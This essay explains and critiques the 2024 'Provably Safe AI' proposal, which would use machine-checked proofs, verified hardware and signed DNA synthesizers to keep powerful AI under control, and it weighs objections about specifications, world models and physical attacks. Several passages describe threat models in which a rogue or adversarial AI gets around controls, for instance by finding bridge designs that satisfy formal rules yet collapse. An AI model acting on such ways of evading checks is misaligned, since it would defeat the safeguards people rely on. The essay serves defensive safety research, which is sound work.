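# Goldhaber and Omohundro's "Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects" and its answers to critics

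## The post, its background and its fourteen projects

Provably safe AI is a proposal to keep powerful artificial intelligence under control using mathematical proof. Its proponents want the software and hardware that society depends on, including the chips that run AI, to have machine-checked proofs that they cannot break set limits. In August 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro made the case for it in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk. Omohundro had helped originate the proposal the year before. Goldhaber was then director of FAR.Labs, a job he held from mid-2023 to early 2025, according to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI. The essay is short, and roughly half of it is a list of fourteen projects.

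### How formal verification works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the model of that system covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only the cases somebody thought to try.

The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes a small example of verification. A program called Abs takes a whole number x and should return its absolute value, y. The code returns −x when x is below zero and x otherwise. The programmer also writes a condition that the result must meet, 0 ≤ y. This condition is the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Dafny then proves that the condition holds for every whole number x, which no series of tests could establish.

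The proof is sound, but the specification is too weak. A program that always returns 0 also meets the condition, so Dafny accepts it. To exclude that program, the programmer has to add that y equals either x or −x. The verifier cannot detect the omission because it checks the code only against the written condition, not the programmer's intent.

A proof also assumes something about where the code will run. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper or lower limit. Java's standard integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the most negative one has no positive counterpart. Java's built-in absolute-value function returns a negative number for it, as the developers acknowledged in OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a request to change the language. The same Abs code therefore meets the strengthened specification in Dafny's arithmetic but not in Java's. AI safety researchers call such assumptions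 the world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The world model for Abs consists of a few facts about arithmetic, while one for a machine that makes DNA would have to include some biology.

Errors in this layer can last for decades. In *Extra, Extra*, the Google engineer Joshua Bloch (2006) described a bug in a binary search, a routine for finding an entry in a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved the routine correct and then tested it for a well-known programming book. The routine adds two positions in the list and halves the sum. On a real machine, the sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest integer available, and wrap round to a negative number. This only happens with lists of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

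The remaining part is the proof checker. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while checking one is mechanical. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the paper that launched the proposal, gives the example of MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker takes 300 lines of Python. Nobody needs to trust whoever found the proof. An AI with unknown motives can supply a program and a proof together, and a small trusted checker, acting as a gatekeeper, lets the program run only if the proof is valid.

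People do have to trust the specification and the world model. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware), publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume, among other things, that the hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it, that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM chips are correct, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions rather than the proof checking.

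### From the 2023 paper to Dickson's critique

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, dated their paper 6 September 2023. They start by observing that training a model to behave well protects poorly against people who want it to behave badly, especially once copies of the model circulate freely. They propose building safeguards into the software and hardware an AI acts through. Each program would come with a proof that running it satisfies certain specifications, an idea called proof-carrying code that comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Chips, drones and laboratory machines would operate under provable contracts, the paper's term for tamper-sensing hardware that acts only under fixed formal rules.

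Tegmark and Omohundro's worked example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. With provable infrastructure, the design software would not release a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, the data centre would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones would not take off. In this scheme, AI may write the code and the proofs but never the proof checker, and humans control the specifications with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They expect neural networks to discover the algorithms and AI to then turn those into ordinary code.

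Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks). Their argument for "only" uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property of it has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a capable enough AI may find it. The argument applies to a real machine only to the extent that the formal description of the machine is accurate.

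In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors, including Goldhaber, Omohundro and Tegmark, broadened the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper describes a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which certifies how well an AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. Provably safe AI is a strict form of Guaranteed Safe AI, which also allows guarantees that only bound the probability of harm. The paper ranks world models by the safety they would provide, from no model at all, through a black-box simulator learned from data, to models verified as sound simplifications of physical law. It also shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe within it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about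 37% over a thousand steps, so long tasks need very accurate models.

Goldhaber and Omohundro discussed the programme in July 2024 and published their summary on 9 August. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a long critique of the whole approach, followed on 19 or 20 August, depending on the listing. Neither was a response to the other. The post came first, and Dickson was criticising the papers of 2023 and 2024 and does not cite the post. His five challenges are that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, that the worst threats are too complex to model, that the data to set up such models do not exist, that AI will help too late, and that nobody can easily confirm that a physical machine matches the one in a proof.

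The post became a reply to Dickson's essay when Omohundro commented under the essay at 01:46 UTC on 20 August. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but said he drew different conclusions from them, and he sent readers to the post for some of those conclusions. He then defended the position at length in the same thread.

### The argument

Goldhaber and Omohundro begin by warning that there may be little time. They cite "Situational Awareness", a 165-page document of June 2024 in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. They hold that even if Aschenbrenner is wrong, humanity must start preparing immediately if the chance of "transformative" AI by 2030 is greater than, say, 10%. Transformative AI is AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

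Infrastructure has to be prepared for powerful AI. Power grids, phone networks and the internet are full of flaws, and current physical and digital security barely holds off human attackers. With powerful AI, those attackers could do enormous damage. Programmers have had a way to prevent software flaws, in principle, since Alan Turing's 1949 paper on proving programs correct. They seldom use it because it takes advanced mathematical skill, but Goldhaber and Omohundro expect AI to make it more practical. At the time of the post, AI systems were getting better at proving theorems and at writing code together with its proof. With autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary text, designs or code into formal statements, they could work through the world's existing software and replace it with verified equivalents.

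Goldhaber and Omohundro then apply the same reasoning to hardware, which they admit is a much larger job and would need formal methods grounded in physics. They also apply it to money, contracts, voting and government. They think the rules of these institutions can be formalized too, and that secure hardware can carry them out.

Goldhaber and Omohundro argue briefly against two rival policies, pausing frontier AI development and limiting open models. They think a pause would be unstable, because China or another country could press ahead while the United States stood still. They think limits on open models fail for a similar reason, since anyone can put a model's weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and in July 2024 Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, an open model comparable with the best closed ones. A commenter objected that even an unstable pause could be worth having, because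 it gives people more time, and that a pause in one country still leaves fewer people building dangerous systems. Omohundro partly conceded the point when he replied to another comment, which doubted that the programme could be an alternative to pausing. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause and would welcome one, but thought it would bring a short extension at best, useful only if people spent the time working out provable safety. On that account a pause and the programme are compatible, and the post's case against pausing is weaker than it first looks, though the rest of its argument doesn't depend on that case.

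The last step concerns politics. Societies tend to act on a threat only after it has hurt them, and then they act fast. An AI-driven attack that took down the power grid, the financial system or the communication networks would create a huge demand for infrastructure that AI cannot break, and whoever had a detailed plan ready would have great influence over what came next. Omohundro acknowledged in his comment to Dickson that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life. Each verified system put into use would then leave less for human attackers or a rogue AI to exploit. Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that, in the long run, people could use powerful AI to work on cancer or the climate while proofs ruled out runaway self-improvement.

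### Preparing for tools that did not yet exist

Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest that if AI will soon do the proving and the programming, a large engineering effort with the tools of 2024 is mostly wasted. They imagine a software team that spends a year designing, building and testing a system to control an industrial process safely with AI. Two years later, they suggest, an AI tool may be able to produce a formally verified version in an afternoon from a specification of the requirements.

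The future tool cannot work without a specification. Dafny and its relatives were the best developed of the tools Goldhaber and Omohundro had in mind, and even these need an exact account of what the programming language means and what the program should do. They therefore recommend working on specifications and plans first. Omohundro wrote more bluntly in the comments that AI would do most of the work, but people have to know what they want it to accomplish, and they can settle that before AI becomes dangerous.

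### The fourteen projects

Four of the projects would produce specifications or make them portable. Project 1 would develop better methods for writing specifications, along with databases of existing elements that engineers could search by meaning. Project 9 would extend this work to a library of safety specifications that people can combine and reuse, with adversarial processes that continually look for gaps and research on how to tell whether a specification is complete. Mathematicians write proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle, which check each step, while programmers verify code in Dafny, Alloy or PRISM, and the two groups of tools share almost nothing. Project 2 would translate between them, so that a Dafny user could use every theorem in Lean. Project 3 would give the standard methods of statistics and machine learning formal definitions, with provable bounds on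 how they behave. As the advice recommends, these projects would supply input for future tools.

Another three projects would build formal models of engineering and security, which the argument needs to extend beyond software. Project 4 would formally codify each engineering discipline, starting from fundamental physics, so that engineers can prove properties of their designs and AI can generate designs that come with proofs. Project 7 covers mechanical engineering, where much of the working practice has not been formalized, although a good deal of mathematics now has. Project 5 covers security and cryptography. It would verify human designs, generate new ones, and translate existing designs into formal terms so that AI can rebuild them without their vulnerabilities.

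The largest group of projects is hardware and demonstrations. These partly conflict with the advice to wait, but Goldhaber and Omohundro want them as evidence that the approach works and to have something to hand over when demand arrives.

- Project 6 is to pick a domain and show that an adversary with stated capabilities cannot push a system into a stated unsafe condition. The stated set of attackers and abilities is the adversary class, and a security proof holds only against it.
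- Project 8 is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Researchers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, verify human designs and have AI generate new ones. Goldhaber and a sceptical commenter later bet on it.
- Project 11 is basic hardware with mathematically provable security: tamper-evident sensors, secure memory, verifiable computing units. Provable contracts would need parts like these.
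- Project 12 is "digital twins", accurate simulations of digital or physical systems. Suggested subjects include the workflows people use to evaluate AI, and secure buildings whose specifications reflect a wide range of human preferences.
- Project 13 is small networks that are provably secure from the hardware up, for instance a camera system, which governments or companies could adopt after a disaster.

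The remaining two projects concern process and governance, because verified components are of little use if nobody agrees on how to specify them or requires their use. Project 10 would turn the Guaranteed Safe AI framework into a working development method. Someone has to decide which world model is relevant to a domain, how to search adversarially for missing specifications, and how to revise both over time. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose prizes for parts of this work and ask whether a prize system could itself have a safety specification that keeps people from gaming it. Project 14 covers industry standards for verifying software and hardware, and policy work on treaties enforced by hardware that runs only constrained AI models.

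### What the post predicted

Several statements in the post include dates, and Goldhaber and Omohundro endorse them to different degrees. In the firmest, they report that many researchers in the field believed AI theorem proving at the level of human PhDs was "likely about two years away", which means around August 2026.

Goldhaber and Omohundro make their boldest statements in what they call a potential positive scenario. In 2025, groups that see the promise of the approach fine-tune Llama 4, Meta's next open model, into a powerful generator of verified software and hardware. The model spreads widely, and people give it their documentation and code and get back optimised, provably secure replacements. As a result, "the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear." Chipmakers then use the model to produce provably correct chips, cryptographic protocols lose their weaknesses, including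 those that quantum computers could exploit, and graphics processors change to run only constrained models. The scenario describes what could happen if people acted. When a commenter offered to bet against some of the projects, Omohundro said he was claiming that they should happen, not that they would.

The remaining figure comes from Manifold, a prediction site where people trade in play money. Goldhaber and Omohundro cite its estimate of a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026, and conclude that detailed plans made over the next two years would be very valuable. They introduce the number straight after describing an attack on the power grid or the banks, but the market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, defined a warning shot by its effect on AI organisations. A single event had to make at least two major ones, from a list that included OpenAI,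 DeepMind and Microsoft, turn sharply towards alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. A blackout would count only if it changed the laboratories' priorities in this way, and a harmless demonstration could count too.

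## Can safety be written down precisely?

A proof needs a written requirement, so the programme depends on whether people can state exactly what powerful AI must never cause. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were confident that this was possible, writing that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", with exact guardrails on what may happen in them. Their critics mostly accept this for software but doubt it for bodies and societies.

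### What the critics think nobody can specify

Dickson's second challenge in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that the worst threats are too complex to model. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it will never make anything harmful requires defining harm and then predicting which sequences cause it. A sequence might be the genome of a new virus, or something inserted into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Even for viruses alone, Dickson thinks a precise prediction would take a complete physical simulation of the virus and a human body over several years.

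To show how far off that is, he cites a 2022 University of Illinois simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which had about two billion atoms. The researchers had chosen an unusually simple cell to keep the work manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the Illinois cell and the interactions between them added no computation, simulating the body for one year would take roughly a billion billion times as much work.

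Dickson thinks misinformation is an even harder case. A chatbot's developers cannot know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so they cannot tell whose minds they would have to model. They would also struggle to define the harm, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

A commenter pointed out to Dickson that Guaranteed Safe AI allows specifications that only bound the probability of harm. Dickson replied that for threats like these the guarantee would have to be close to 100% to be interesting. His point holds where attackers can try repeatedly. If each request had a 1% chance of yielding a dangerous pathogen, a person who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Dickson also suspected that even a weak guarantee would need nearly as much modelling as a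 strong one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with experience in cryptography, raised a related doubt in a comment on *Provably Safe AI*. He asked whether anyone could formalize social systems, and the properties people want them to have, when philosophers have settled so little about human values and what an agent is. He didn't expect them to settle these questions in time. AI might eventually do the philosophy, but he thought getting it to do so was also a hard and badly neglected problem.

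A commenter under Dickson's essay argued that some safety requirements are hard to specify even for software. The commenter strongly favours code that comes with proofs, and thinks programmers can specify a great deal about a program's own behaviour, such as that it never writes outside its allotted memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter contrasted these with a requirement that the program never send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown fault in a MySQL 5.1.32 database server somewhere on the internet. That requirement concerns every system the program might ever reach, and the proof checker doesn't contain the code of those systems. A programmer could forbid the program to affect anything at all, but then it would be useless. The commenter added that biology would be much harder than software, because software's behaviour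 is exact and repeatable.

### The DNA synthesizer

Omohundro answered that he wanted something far simpler than Dickson supposed. He wrote that anyone can buy a DNA synthesizer for a few thousand dollars, with no controls on what it makes. He proposed that the machine refuse any sequence that a responsible body has not approved. The body might keep a whitelist or sign each approved sequence cryptographically, attaching a code that others can check but not forge.

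The specification is then a single rule: the machine makes a sequence only if it carries a valid signature from the approving body. Checking a signature requires no biology, only a calculation on the sequence and a published key, so programmers can state the rule exactly and prove that the control software obeys it. Tamper-sensing hardware would have to stop the owner from bypassing that software.

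The proof therefore establishes that the machine makes no unapproved DNA. The people who approve the DNA must still judge whether it is harmless. If they sign a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine makes it, and the proof is still valid. They must also consider what a buyer could assemble from several orders, which a rule applied to one order at a time doesn't cover. Dickson cites work in which researchers constructed infectious horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA fragments.

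Approvers can also be too strict. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the sceptic who bet against the unpickable lock, challenged readers of the post to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on gene drives (engineered genes that spread through wild populations). A whitelist blocks all new work until somebody approves it. Omohundro accepts this restriction. He thinks people should be extremely conservative when nobody can tell what is safe, and he points out that biohazard labs already need committees to approve risky work.

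Hatfield-Dodds complained in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a world model and a specification only move the problem elsewhere. The whitelist does this too, but it still seems worthwhile. According to Omohundro, someone who wants smallpox now only needs to buy a machine. With the whitelist, that person would have to deceive a committee or steal its key.

Another commenter called Dickson's reading a straw man, saying the proposal had always been to check narrower questions. The commenter quoted a passage by the proponents about synthesizers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which would not require simulating human bodies. But proponents had also made broader claims. Tegmark and Omohundro had written of AI that would not release a biochemical design unless it was provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed to keep the risk of harmful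 applications below a set bound for any given sequence. A whitelist can't provide either guarantee for a new molecule. Dickson's objection holds against those broader claims, but not against the device Omohundro later defended.

### Verifying infrastructure instead of AI

Omohundro argues the same way about verification in general. People often object to verification by citing the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He replies that engineers needn't verify every program, only those they have designed to be verifiable. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, as can happen when it must satisfy a large set of logical conditions at once, engineers can give it a time limit and a safe fallback action. They can't prove that the search will succeed, but they can prove that the system will respond in time.

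Omohundro also denies that a proof about a physical system has to simulate it. For example, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation m·d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its displacement from rest. Its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed, never changes. This proves that x can never exceed √(2E/k) in size, without computing the motion step by step. A commenter thought such shortcuts very unlikely for complex neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints. This weakens Dickson's claim that precise guarantees need full simulations. It doesn't show how to prove that a virus is harmless, because nobody has found a quantity that limits disease as energy limits the spring's motion.

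The constraints Omohundro has in mind apply to infrastructure, so his plan doesn't require anyone to define a good AI. When a commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that his focus was on software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation.

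In the MySQL example, engineers would also prove that the server withstands any series of requests, rather than that each program is harmless to every server. The commenter who raised the example had already said that proofs of a program's own security should not be that difficult. But the method works only for things people can rebuild. Nobody can replace the human immune system with a verified one, so protection against a virus has to come from controls on the machines that could make it.

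Even for infrastructure, somebody has to list what counts as a failure. In September 2024 Omohundro named ten ways malicious people or AIs could profit from controlling self-driving cars, including murder for hire, stealing deliveries, insurance fraud and blocking roads, and said there were many more. A specification that the car never hits anyone would prevent the murders but still allow the car to block roads. He suggested enforcing coarse but precise safety criteria. This seems sensible, but coarse criteria will miss some harms and forbid some harmless behaviour.

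Dai pressed Omohundro on how much this modest aim could achieve. Omohundro had suggested formalizing mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting, in which the cost of voting on an issue rises with the square of the number of votes cast. A proof could show that a machine counts such votes correctly, but it would not settle Dai's question of whether the rule leads a society to good decisions. Dai replied that the lower ambition made the plan more feasible but left out many dangers, including bioweapons designed by AI, so he doubted that the plan could replace a pause.

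Omohundro answered that the ambition was low only for the first stage. He argued that people need unbreakable hardware running correct software before they can have social contracts that everyone trusts the system to carry out. Later stages might put absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on uncontrolled self-improvement. Building in this order is reasonable. But while engineers can measure computing power, Omohundro also lists limits on "AI agency" and "harmful evolution", which again use words that Dai doubts anyone can define.

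Dai then asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible, in the near future, to define the classes of AI-driven attack and the properties a defence should have. He said cryptographers had taken decades to define precisely concepts that seemed much simpler. This objection is harder for Omohundro to answer because it also applies to the first stage.

### What Gödel's theorem supports

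Omohundro told Dickson's readers that his approach "is not optional". He repeated the 2023 paper's appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, this time saying that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof.

The theorem is narrower than that. It applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It guarantees a proof of a statement φ from the axioms T only when φ is true in every model of T, meaning every situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms hold. In symbols, if T ⊨ φ then T ⊢ φ. Omohundro stated it correctly elsewhere in the same thread.

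An actual system is only one of the models its axioms allow. Suppose the single axiom for an office network is that everyone who logs in knows a password, and no outsider happens to know one. Then no outsider logs in, but this can't be proved from the axiom, which is also true of an office where an outsider has stolen a password and used it. An engineer can add a second axiom, that no outsider knows a password, and the proof then takes one line. Whether that axiom is true depends on how careful the staff are. Omohundro acknowledged that people can add any belief they like as an axiom, and that if the belief is false, the guarantees that depend on it can fail.

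The argument works better for purely digital systems. A complete list of a machine's states and the steps between them describes essentially one model, so every question about which states the machine can reach has a provable answer. But the proof may be impossibly long. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, which is too many to check one at a time. Omohundro recommends designing systems so that shorter proofs exist.

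A missing proof may mean that the system has a vulnerability, that the axioms leave out a fact that protects the system, or that nobody has found the proof yet. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose φ, since it applies only after people have turned "safe" into a formula.

### A bridge that follows the rules

Omohundro cited the world's roughly five million bridges against Dickson's view that guarantees about the physical world will only ever be rough and short-lived. Many bridges have stood for centuries, and engineers build new ones with confidence because they have precise rules, equations and tables of materials. He proposed writing those rules in Lean, the proof assistant. The claim that a particular design follows them would then be a theorem, and anyone could check its proof by computer without trusting the engineer, who might be incompetent or corrupt.

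A commenter replied that the rules for bridge design work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. The commenter expected that, if told to, they could easily build a bridge that met modern design principles and then collapsed, by searching for designs that follow the rules but are too weak. An AI that wanted the bridge to fall could do the same search, and every design it submitted would come with a valid proof that it met the rules.

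Omohundro said he should have been clearer that the bridge example was meant to show that formal methods could at least match current practice and also let everyone see that the designer had followed the rules. He agreed that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. To handle such adversaries, he proposed proofs over the whole space of an attacker's possible actions, using a method called branch and bound. The verifier divides the space into regions, proves a limit on the worst outcome in each, discards the regions shown to be safe and divides the rest again.

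That improves on checking a design against a rulebook, but it still starts from a written description of what an attacker can do and what counts as collapse. Omohundro's example is the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which fell in 2024 after a container ship lost power and struck a pier, killing six people. He asked whether the designers could have anticipated such a collision in 1977. Proving that their design met the rules of the day would have prevented the collapse only if those rules had required piers that could survive being hit by that ship.

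Another commenter asked how anyone would prove that the ship would not lose power. Proving it from basic physics is hopeless, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously correct. Omohundro replied that engineers can't prevent all physical failures, but can limit how likely they are and how much damage they do.

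### One gap or two

Quinn Dougherty, who runs a newsletter on Guaranteed Safe AI, took a position between the two camps in October 2025. He says a secure system can fail in two ways. The code may not do what the specification requires, or the specification may not match what people need to be true in the world (the world-specification gap). A proof rules out the first failure but not the second. Dougherty therefore treats verification as one slice of Swiss cheese, a common image in safety engineering for layers of defence that cover each other's holes.

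He is optimistic about specifications for pure functions, which compute an output from an input and affect nothing else. But he expects that a strong optimizer would exploit any specification people wrote for human values, or even for mechanical engineering. He wants to use proofs to harden infrastructure such as SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, and has given up on proving that an AI is "correct". He had conceded part of Dickson's case by August 2024, when he wrote that the Tegmark and Omohundro paper sounded too much like a plan to capture alignment in specifications and prove the software correct.

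Dougherty reports that Omohundro told him by email that he would rather try to close the world-specification gap than fully embrace layered defence. Omohundro made a similar point under Dickson's essay, where he wrote that he expected people would have to combine proven parts in unproven ways for some time, but warned that every unproven aspect is a potential vulnerability. His worry is reasonable, because layers protect best against accidents that affect each layer independently, while an intelligent attacker will look for a way through all of them at once. Yet the bridge and synthesizer examples favour Dougherty. Both require a judgement about the world that the proof doesn't cover, and Omohundro has no general method for including that judgement in the proof.

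An open trial could narrow the disagreement. Engineers would publish a specification for one dangerous device, perhaps a synthesizer, and its adversary class. Outsiders would then try to cause harm without violating the specification, while ordinary laboratories used the device for their work. Project 6 on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list comes close, but it tests only whether an attacker can force a condition the designers have already labelled unsafe. The trial would also have to count unlisted harms and legitimate experiments that the device blocked. If both counts fell towards zero as the engineers revised the specification, Omohundro's hope of closing the gap would look realistic, at least for that device. If each revision allowed new harms, or prevented them only by blocking most research, Dougherty's layers would be the better plan.

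## Does a proof about a model hold for a physical object?

Even if engineers agree on exactly what a device must never do, their proof is about a mathematical description of the device, and the real device may differ from it. Three of Dickson's five challenges concern this difference. Omohundro answers them with physics, tamper-sensing hardware and cryptography.

### Symbols, measurements and the machine on the desk

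Dickson's first challenge is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to look for design errors in its landing navigation system. The tool checked the system's internal logic for every permitted input, but it couldn't show that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

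Dickson adds that no engineered system has a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. A commenter offered a counterexample, ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system now used in aircraft, which researchers verified in 2015. Another commenter found in the paper that the researchers had proved only part of the problem and studied other issues in simulation. They had also assumed that aircraft respond correctly to commands and have no mechanical faults. Their proof does concern moving aircraft, which is more than Dickson allows, but it holds only if the aircraft behave as they do in the model.

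Some people who are far more worried about AI than Dickson share his objection. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects waiting for a proof. It argues that a proof can't guarantee what an AI will actually do, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

The third challenge is about data, because a modeller needs a physical system's starting state as well as its laws to predict what it will do. In 2024 Google researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. People had checked only a few hundred of the map's roughly 50,000 cells for errors. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that even with perfect physics, one can't tell whether a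 molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Dickson replies that collecting such facts is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

Dickson's fifth challenge would remain even if the model and the data were perfect. Someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a proof of safety can't easily tell whether it matches the machine in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. To find out, the buyer would need the full design and would have to take the machine apart, and that much access creates its own security risks. A chatbot's buyer can't do this because the chatbot runs on a remote computer. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous, intensive inspections, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

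A commenter made a similar point about the container ship that destroyed the Baltimore bridge. For a ship not to hit a bridge, engineers must design it safely, managers must approve the design without cutting features, shipwrights must build it as drawn, and the crew must follow the manuals. All of this has to go right for some 60,000 ships. A proof helps with the design, but the commenter thought the other steps failed more often. Omohundro agreed that this is true today. In future, he expects robots to do much of the physical work and each object to have a digital twin, so that formal rules can govern manufacture and maintenance too. That would help only if the twin stays accurate, which Dickson doubts.

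### Proving bounds without a simulation

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than ten electronvolts, so the devices people want to protect are well within that range. Cosmic rays sometimes exceed it, but Omohundro thinks an attacker would find such energies extremely difficult to produce.

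Calculations can be infeasible even when the physical laws are known, so Omohundro relies on bounds, such as the limit x ≤ √(2E/k) on the displacement of a mass on a spring. If the energy E is 0.5 joules and the stiffness k is 100 newtons per metre, the displacement can never exceed √(1/100), or 0.1 metres.

An engineer can calculate the bound from a maximum energy and a minimum stiffness, without measuring the starting position and speed exactly. If the measurements show only that E is at most 0.55 joules and k is at least 95 newtons per metre, the bound rises to about 0.108 metres. This is a good answer to Dickson's third challenge when the object is a simple machine, but not when it is a human body.

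The bound fails, however, if somebody pushes the mass. An attacker who adds 1.5 joules raises the total to 2 joules and the limit to 0.2 metres, and one who keeps pushing in time with the motion can raise it much further. To cover such an attacker, the engineer has to cap the energy that anyone can add at W, which gives x ≤ √(2(E + W)/k). Something physical, perhaps a sealed case or a weak power supply, then has to enforce W, and the engineer has to model that too. Omohundro recognised the problem and gave the example of an attacker who interferes with the manufacture of steel beams so that they lack the strength that mechanical engineers assume.

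A bound can also be correct but too wide to be useful. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro described a general method in which the verifier encloses each quantity in a range and proves that the results stay out of the unsafe region. A commenter replied that for a large language model the ranges would become too wide to exclude anything. Omohundro illustrated the problem with the expression x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the method treats the two copies of x as unrelated and so puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better methods keep track of such relations.

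In the same comment, Omohundro accepted that bounding large neural networks might not be fruitful. He would instead have the AI write a simpler control program and prove that program safe. The commenter replied that developers who did this for every dangerous use would fall hopelessly behind their competitors. The commenter added that the better methods wouldn't make the original approach workable, because tracking every relation takes exponential time.

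### Between particle physics and steel

Engineers design bridges using higher-level models, not particle physics. Omohundro describes such models as a stack in which each layer justifies the one above. In a chip, for example, the digital logic depends on a physical layout, which depends on the behaviour of electric fields and materials. He wants to write every layer in a proof assistant, and projects 4 and 7 on the post's list would begin this work.

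A commenter doubted that the layers connect so neatly. Engineers make different simplifying assumptions for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, and often take their numbers from experiments at the level they are working on. They also overbuild to dampen effects they can't model well. The commenter thought an educated person who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze couldn't predict the forms ice takes under high pressure. On this view, the need to fill gaps with measurements would be "the death of anything like formal verification".

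Another commenter defended Carroll, arguing that physicists know what they leave out at each step and why, and that someone with unlimited computing power could calculate water's freezing point from the Standard Model alone. But the commenter noted that physicists seemed able to calculate directly from quarks for only about two protons or neutrons, while a single oxygen nucleus has sixteen. They said they probably agreed with the first commenter about formal verification.

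I̶t is quite possible that both are right.

Carroll's claim is about which laws are true, but a safety proof also needs a theorem connecting those laws to a particular beam or chip. Where that theorem is missing, engineers can put a measured value into the proof as an axiom, with a margin for error. Omohundro accepts this and points out that engineering handbooks are full of such values. But the margin usually reflects ordinary wear and accidents, and an attacker can look for conditions nobody measured.

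### Attacks below the modelled layer

Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, shows how a proof about a model can fail to hold for a physical object. In the digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell has no effect on any other, but the cells in a physical chip are so small and close together that accessing some of them very frequently can change the values stored in their neighbours. Attackers have used this to obtain cryptographic keys. A program can therefore leak a key on a real chip despite a valid proof that it never reveals one.

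Chipmakers have used formal methods for decades, because they can't easily fix a chip after selling it. Omohundro notes that they have mostly verified digital logic, which doesn't cover Rowhammer. Even for digital logic, they verify only parts of a design. A hardware engineer in Dickson's thread cited a 2023 paper in which proving one division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computing, and said that engineers still test whole chips by simulation.

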